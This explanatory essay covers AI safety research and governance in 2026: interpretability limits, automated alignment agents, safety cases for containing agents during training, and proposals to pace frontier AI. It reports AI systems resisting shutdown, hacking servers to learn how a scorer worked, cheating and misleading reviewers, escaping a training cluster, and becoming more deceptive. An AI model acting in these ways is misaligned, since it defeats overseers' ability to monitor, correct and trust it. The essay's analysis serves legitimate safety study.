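Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were alarmed by a new element in Astra's design. They worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the design and taking it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts the effects of AI, urged the company behind Astra to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning readable.

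### What a trend leaves out

Forecasters can predict a good deal about future models without any of these tools. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen fairly steadily since 2024, so extending a straight line through past scores has given a reasonable estimate of the next year's best. This can help a government decide when to have defences ready, or help a company judge when a new model will need stronger security.

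But the index measures only how well a model performs at full effort. It could not have shown, for instance, which of the models in Palisade's experiments would resist being shut down. A forecaster might have predicted in 2025 that agents would soon be able to break into a company's servers, but the trend would have given no reason to expect them to do it to learn how a scorer worked.

People can also track bad behaviour over time, as OpenAI could have done with cheating during training. This works only for behaviour that somebody has thought to measure, and only while the causes of the trend stay the same. If measured cheating falls each year because models have become better at recognising tests, the trend will look like improvement even as the danger grows.

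### Arguments that full understanding is impossible

Some writers argue that no tools, however good, would let people predict or understand a superhuman machine. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge argued in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that creating minds greater than ours would make the future impossible for us to foresee. Chess illustrates part of the reasoning. You can't predict every move of a program that plays better than you, because if you could, you could play as well as it does by making those moves yourself.

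An outcome can be predictable even when the steps towards it aren't. Eliezer Yudkowsky has often pointed out that you can predict that a very strong chess program will win without being able to predict its moves. But this prediction depends on knowing that the program is trying to win. Someone who knew only that it was extremely good at chess, and not whether its makers had built it to win or to lose, could not predict the result. People are unsure what goals a trained model has. The chess example is therefore a reason to study models' goals, and it offers little reassurance until someone has done so.

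*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), by Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues, argues more formally that no program can examine every program and always decide correctly whether running it would harm people. Suppose such a checker existed. For any program *P*, we could write a second program that runs *P* in a harmless simulation and causes harm if, and only if, *P* finishes. The checker's verdict on the second program would then reveal whether *P* finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every *P*, so the checker cannot exist.

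The proof is sound, but it applies to a checker that has to be right about every possible program. A different checker could return "safe" when it had a proof and "don't know" otherwise, and people could run only the programs it passed. Engineers already build some software this way. In 2009 an Australian team completed a proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. The proof took about 200,000 lines to cover about 8,700 lines of code. But the team designed the code so that they could prove things about it, and nobody designs a language model's parameters that way.

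The argument also does not depend on intelligence, since it applies equally to programs that could never outwit anyone. People use software safely every day without a universal checker. A superhuman AI differs in how much harm could result from being wrong about that particular program, and the theorem does not address this.

A much older claim is that no mind can fully understand itself. In a version of this claim in *The Sensory Order* (1952), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that anything that classifies objects must be more complex than those objects, so a brain can never explain itself in full detail. It is doubtful that this difference in complexity makes full self-explanation impossible, since a short computer program can print a complete copy of its own text. Someone with a complete description of a system may still be unable to predict everything it will do. Still, Hayek himself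 thought that brains could understand the general principles by which they work.

People who study a language model are studying something other than themselves, and they can divide the work. Probably no engineer understands every part of an airliner, but the manufacturer's staff together know enough to make it safe. Dividing the work is harder with a trained model. People design an airliner's parts to be understood separately, whereas Lindsey and colleagues found that several mechanisms contributed to almost every answer they examined. Dividing the work also does not reduce the total amount, which is one reason researchers want AI to do most of it.

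### AI that does safety research

Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had reported that AI agents did better than human researchers on one open problem, training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. In a larger test in August, described in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of other models. These included deception, flattery and complying with "jailbreaks" (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training).

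Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method and apply it to a small open model for about half an hour. Three to five tests then measured the bad behaviour. The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − old score)/(1 − old score)

A rise from 0.4 to 0.7 therefore counts as 0.5. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is pulled down sharply when a method works on only some of the tests. Shares of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.02 have an ordinary average of 0.34 but a geometric mean of 0.17.

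For all ten problems, the best method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and it still worked on larger models. The researchers compared the agents with 28 people who had worked in AI safety for an average of two and a half years. These people proposed ideas for seven of the problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on deception, while the people closed 20 per cent.

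That comparison favours the agents. Each person had up to eight hours to write down an idea and could not revise it after seeing results, whereas the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts. Some of the winning score is luck. If 150 equally good methods each had a random error of about 3 points, the best would come out roughly 8 points too high. That is too little to explain a difference of 65 points, but the chance to revise might explain much of it. Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct contest, and suggest that people choose the tests, agents search for methods and people then refine those methods.

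The methods also made the models worse at following detailed instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The safety scores do not reflect this decline, and the check for lost ability passed the methods because it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. A blog version of the study has the bolder title *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but a check that coarse is weak support for "reliably".

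In an experiment closer to what companies would need, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, before that model had received most of its usual alignment training. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 per cent on an automated audit of the ten behaviours, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. But Sonnet 5 had been trying to raise the score on that same audit, so the result is weak evidence about behaviour the audit doesn't cover. The two models were also only 2 points apart on the Epoch index, and people will most need help from a weaker model when the gap is large.

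### Checking the work

The agents sometimes cheated. A monitoring program flagged 39 of their 1,601 methods, and in 26 of them the agent had resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score. In 8 cases the agent tried to mislead the program that reviewed its proposals. None of the cheating produced a result that the researchers reported. However, the reviewer and the final judge of suspected cheating both ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, so they may share its blind spots, and the count covers only the cheating they caught.

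In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that the plan could fail even if the agents never cheated. It is easy to check whether a method raised a test score, but much harder to check whether the test measures what matters, or whether a hundred experiments together show that a new model is safe. If people often misjudge such questions and train agents to give answers that people approve of, the agents will learn to make the mistakes that people don't notice.

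Adding up evidence is especially risky when it all comes from copies of one model. Suppose ten studies each have a 20 per cent chance of being wrong. The chance that all ten are wrong is about one in 10 million (0.2^10) if their errors are independent, but at least 5 per cent if they all rely on the same assumption and it has a 5 per cent chance of being false. Human researchers share assumptions too, but they did not all go through the same training.

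Bowkis and colleagues point out that other sciences recover from such mistakes because later results expose them. Physicists believed for decades that light travelled through an invisible substance called the ether, until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon the idea. That mistake did no great harm while it lasted, but a wrong conclusion that a superhuman AI is safe could lead a company to release it, and it might then be too late to correct the mistake.

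They see two possible ways forward. Researchers could train agents on questions whose answers people can check and hope that good judgement carries over to questions whose answers people can't check, or they could break hard questions into parts that people can judge. No one has yet shown that either approach works for the hardest questions, and the second leaves open how to combine the parts. The Löbian obstacle was a theoretical version of the same difficulty, since an agent could not prove in general that an equally strong successor's reasoning was sound.

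The objection is much weaker where something simpler than an AI can check the result. Chen and colleagues chose well-measured problems partly for this reason. In interpretability, an agent could propose that a certain pattern stands for "spider", and a person could replace it with the pattern for "ant" and see whether the answer becomes 6. It would be far harder to confirm an agent's claim that it had found every pattern that matters.

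Mathematical proof is the best case. An AI could write a proof as long as the one for seL4, and a small program that people understand could verify every step, even if the AI was trying to deceive them. However, a proof needs an exact statement of what it should prove. Engineers could write such a statement for an operating system, but nobody has yet written one for the claim that a language model is not trying to mislead its users.

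## Proposals to require understanding before more capable AI

Nobody can yet prove that a language model isn't trying to mislead its users, so a law that required such a proof would amount to a ban. Most proposals since 2025 would require weaker evidence. They differ over who should judge that evidence and what should happen if a developer can't produce it.

### What developers would have to show

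Klotz wants to shift the burden of proof from critics of general AI to its supporters, who would have to show that its risks are manageable. He relies on the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty doesn't justify delaying protection against serious or irreversible harm. He doesn't specify how small a risk must be to count as manageable, but he says that anyone who hopes to design AI without the dangers of human intelligence needs a principled account of how to separate its benefits from its risks, which would take something close to mechanistic understanding.

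The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, of October 2025, goes further and calls for a prohibition on AI that could significantly outperform all humans at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The statement does not specify who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus. The AI Safety Newsletter counted more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports that the institute's own polling found that 64 per cent of people agreed and 5 per cent supported the status quo.

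The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of 28 July 2026 is much more cautious. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down* reports that its first signatories worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta and included chief executives. Fortune (2026) quotes its claim that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. It does not ask anyone to slow down now, as Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

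In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones. The evaluators could check that a company was following its own safety rules even if no one understood its models. On 30 November he added proposals for legislation. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), these would require companies to assess the risks before training a new model, using it internally or releasing it.

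OpenAI's "Towards safety cases for frontier AI training", from 29 September, covers only reinforcement learning. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes its description of safety cases as an "aspirational north star". According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required one review before a model moved from research to internal use and another before release.

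| Proposal | What developers must show | Who judges | If they can't show it | Understanding required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klotz | The risks are manageable | Not stated | Not stated | Close to mechanistic |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Superintelligence will be safe and controllable | Scientists and the public | The ban continues | A bounding argument |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Nothing yet | Not stated | Governments might slow AI, once they have the tools | Trend knowledge |
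| Amodei, September | They follow their safety practices | Outside evaluators | Evaluators report it | Trend knowledge, from tests |
| Amodei, November | The risk to society is acceptable | Government or approved auditors | Authorities can block training, internal use or release | A bound, with no stated margin |
| OpenAI, September | Training, containment and monitoring together prevent harm | OpenAI | OpenAI pauses the run | A bounding argument for one stage |

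The last column is partly interpretation, because none of the proposals uses these terms. Only Klotz's requires a full account of how a model works.

### A safety case for one training run

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that safety-critical industries have used them for decades. Here is an invented outline for a training run in which AI agents attempt a million tasks:

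| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | There is less than a 2 per cent chance that an agent will reach a computer outside the research cluster. |
| Evidence | In tests, agents tried to escape in no more than 1 task in 10,000. Earlier models told to break out failed in all 3,000 attempts. In drills, a monitor stopped 90 per cent of simulated escapes in time. |
| Assumptions | The new model is no better at escaping than the earlier ones, and it behaves in tests as it does in training. The monitor works just as well when the other barriers fail. |
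| What would defeat it | An agent gets out, or agents turn out to behave better when they think they are in a test. |

If each attempt had a 0.1 per cent chance of success, 3,000 attempts would all fail only about 5 per cent of the time (0.999^3000), so the true chance is probably no higher than 0.1 per cent. At that rate, a million tasks would produce up to 100 attempts and an average of up to 0.1 escapes. The monitor would stop nine in ten of those, leaving about a 1 per cent chance that an agent gets out.

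The claim therefore holds with a twofold margin, but only if the assumptions are correct. If agents tried to escape in 1 task in 100 because training had rewarded it, there would be 10,000 attempts, and the chance of at least one escape would be about 63 per cent. If the monitor always missed the attempts that got past the other barriers, the chance would be about 10 per cent even at the original rate of attempts.

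The escape during training on 20 September is the kind of observation that would defeat this safety case. OpenAI found that the model had escaped through a flaw in the settings of DNS, the internet's address book, so a claim that the barriers would hold was false. A useful safety case specifies such observations in advance so that nobody can explain them away.

The example is a bounding argument and, like LA-602, covers only one specific outcome. An agent that stayed inside the cluster could still learn to deceive its users. OpenAI also concedes that it is hard to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power stations, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

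### The argument for understanding first

The usual argument for demanding such evidence before building more capable AI has these premises:

1. A sufficiently capable AI might do harm that nobody could reverse.
2. People can learn from a mistake only if enough of them survive it and can still act.
3. Present knowledge does not rule out such harm or show that it is very unlikely.
4. Waiting would be safer than going ahead.

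If all four premises are true, developers should wait until they can bound the harm. People often leave out the premise about waiting, but the argument needs it because a dangerous option can still be the safest one available.

Extinction would be irreversible, so the argument requires only a realistic chance that AI could cause it. No incident so far has come close. Amodei's most specific warning is that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, which the world could recover from. The case for irreversible harm is based on extrapolation from such events and the theory of instrumental goals. These make irreversible harm plausible but don't establish its probability.

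People can learn from a failure only if some of them survive it, but they may survive and learn from many serious failures before a catastrophic one. The Hugging Face attack, for example, led OpenAI to change how it trains models. If 1 serious failure in 50 were catastrophic, people would see an average of 49 others first. But if the proportion rose to 1 in 2 as AI became more capable, they would see an average of only one. Earlier failures would also be a poor guide if more capable models failed in new ways.

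The claim that present knowledge does not bound the risk is well supported. The best tools for examining a model explain only part of what it does, and nobody has calculated a safety margin for loss of control like the one the Los Alamos physicists had for igniting the atmosphere. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Still, the lack of a bound does not show that the risk is high, since it is consistent with both 1 in 10 and 1 in 10,000.

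The premise about waiting is the most disputed. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, because doing nothing can also cause serious harm. The same objection applies to Klotz's burden of proof. If AI could prevent a pandemic, opponents of building it would have to show that the risks of going without it were manageable. Advocates of understanding AI first therefore have to compare waiting with going ahead, and their critics say that waiting would teach people little and do a great deal of harm.

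### Whether building has to come before theory

Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of mines in 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot published the first general theory of how much work an engine can get from heat. Carnot was trying to explain machines that already existed, so a rule against building engines without a theory would have delayed the theory as well.

But engineers had ways of making boilers safer without that theory. A US law of 1852 required inspectors to test steamboat boilers with water at well above their working pressure. Water hardly compresses, so a weak boiler would leak or split rather than explode. The test was nearly harmless, a boiler that passed had a margin of safety, and a boiler would behave the same whether or not anyone was inspecting it. The test did not prevent every disaster. In 1865 the boilers of the steamboat Sultana exploded on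 the Mississippi and killed more than 1,000 people, but other boats kept running and engineers could keep learning.

AI has its own history of success without theory. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Richard Sutton recalled that chess researchers tried to build human understanding of the game into their programs, but the program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search. In Go, speech recognition and computer vision, general methods that could use more computing power also overtook methods based on what people thought they understood. Sutton concluded that the contents of minds are too complex for researchers to design by hand. If he is right, a company that had to understand every part of its AI would be limited to methods that perform worse.

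Sutton's evidence is about capability, where failure is easy to see because a bad chess program loses. But a model that learns to hide its mistakes may get better scores. His examples show that people can make AI more capable without a theory, but the lack of a theory is also why they find it so hard to predict what the AI will do.

Researchers may also need to study advanced systems directly to learn how they behave. The Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, but Amodei thinks a pause made little sense at the time. The models of that year couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Much of the evidence about shutdown resistance and test recognition comes from later models.

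This is a good argument against having stopped in 2023, but it would also rule out ever stopping, because the next model will always be more informative than the present one. Amodei himself, however, calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and wants time to study them before building much more capable ones. Researchers can also study a model in a sealed laboratory without releasing it.

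### The costs of delay

Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. If so, a delay would lead to many preventable deaths. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would result in 6 million more deaths.

Yet 6 million is about 0.07 per cent of the people now alive. On these assumptions, a year's delay would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.07 percentage points. Counting future generations would lower that threshold further. How much a delay would reduce the risk depends on how people used the time. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce it, but a year in which researchers learned nothing would lose lives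 without reducing the risk. Slowing new models would also do less harm than stopping AI altogether, because doctors and scientists could keep using existing ones.

A delay could also let a less careful developer take the lead. Suppose a careful developer's AI has a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless developer's has a 20 per cent chance, and the careless developer has a 20 per cent chance of finishing first. The overall risk is 8 per cent (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 20). If the careful developer takes an extra year, its own risk might fall to 2 per cent. But if this raises the careless developer's chance of finishing first to 50 per cent, the overall risk rises to 11 per cent. In this example, waiting reduces the risk only if that chance stays below one in three. A delay would avoid this problem if it applied to both developers, or if the careful developer had a large enough lead.

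### Who supports a slowdown

In July 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described AI leaders as agreeing that a slowdown might soon be necessary but that no company could risk going first. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on 29 July that he had discussed the need for one. When Amodei published his essay on 12 September, Altman promised to admit outside evaluators too. Elon Musk of xAI also supported Amodei, but according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he doubted that research would slow and thought companies might instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about dangers that arise during training.

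Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that on 15 September he implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and cited Meta's decision to delay one of its models. Common rules would add little if every company could be trusted to make such decisions. But some Meta employees had signed the July letter, which asks for international tools.

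President Donald Trump also rejected a slowdown in September, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China's state-run Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to preserve American dominance. That suspicion is easy to understand, because Amodei wants to keep advanced chips from China while asking it to cooperate on safety. The US and China have since agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

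On 29 September, Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI. The same day, he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

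Stanton reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026) that legislation has largely stalled but might move once Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. They would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override his veto.

The companies that want a slower pace have taken some steps on their own. Anthropic moved the start of its next model's main training from November to January, and Mynavi News reports that Anthropic will wait longer if its security and safety work isn't ready. But Anthropic also released two new frontier models in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks it is possible to build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, and Mowshowitz asks how Anthropic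 would find out that it can't be done safely.

### Letting capability grow only as fast as the evidence

One position between a ban and an open race is that developers may increase capability only as fast as they produce specified evidence of safety. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a similar step in August, when the company held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it looked for more evidence of alignment in smaller ones. This approach does not require a complete theory, and it lets researchers learn from each system before building the next. But it needs a measure of capability, someone to judge the evidence and some way to check on rivals.

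On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that they have adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) explains that the first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, so a strict version of this rule might have held it back.

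OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. If a model typically gives the correct next piece of text a probability of 1 in 16, its perplexity is 16. But perplexity also depends on how a model divides text into pieces. Suppose one model splits a passage into 100 pieces and has a perplexity of 16, while another splits it into 200 and has a perplexity of 4. Both give the passage the same probability, because 16^100 equals 4^200.

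Companies could correct for this by measuring prediction per character, though they would have to agree on a text that none of their models had seen. A more serious problem is that perplexity does not capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges. A model could therefore stay below the threshold and still become much more capable.

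Amodei would also limit speed, by making developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. Anthropic is trying a wait of 14 days. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026) quotes him comparing the wait to a control rod in a reactor. The wait is closer to the delayed neutrons that made Chicago Pile-1 controllable, because it lengthens the time between generations without changing the gain from each one. A control rod reduces how many new fissions each fission causes.

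With a 90-day wait, a developer could go through only about four generations of models a year, however fast its AI worked. With a 14-day wait, it could go through 26. The wait would not limit how much each generation improved on the last. A developer might also avoid the wait by making many improvements, each too small to count as a large gain.

Someone also has to decide whether the evidence is good enough. OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group may review such decisions, and a committee of its foundation's board can oversee them. The company held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which was more deceptive than its predecessor and exceeded its instructions, so internal review can work. But OpenAI was in a position to skip one release, and its reviewers might face much more pressure if a rival were about to overtake it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) makes a similar objection to Amodei, who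 proposed slowing the race while his company was leading it and preparing to sell shares.

Amodei agrees that nobody should rely on self-regulation alone, and his November plan gives the final decision to public authorities. Mowshowitz supports this but doubts the law could specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't game. Officials would also have to say how much risk is acceptable, and none of these proposals gives a number.

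Developers would need to know that their rivals were following the rules, because precautions are expensive. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, and a competitor could save that computing power by cheating. Outside evaluators working inside a company could check whether it was complying, but Mowshowitz reports that companies have given them less access than promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a shared standards body by early 2027, according to his *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

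Checking compliance between countries would be harder still. Neither the US nor China is likely to let the other's inspectors work inside its leading AI companies. Satellite images can show a large data centre, but not whether it is training a more capable model or answering customers' questions.
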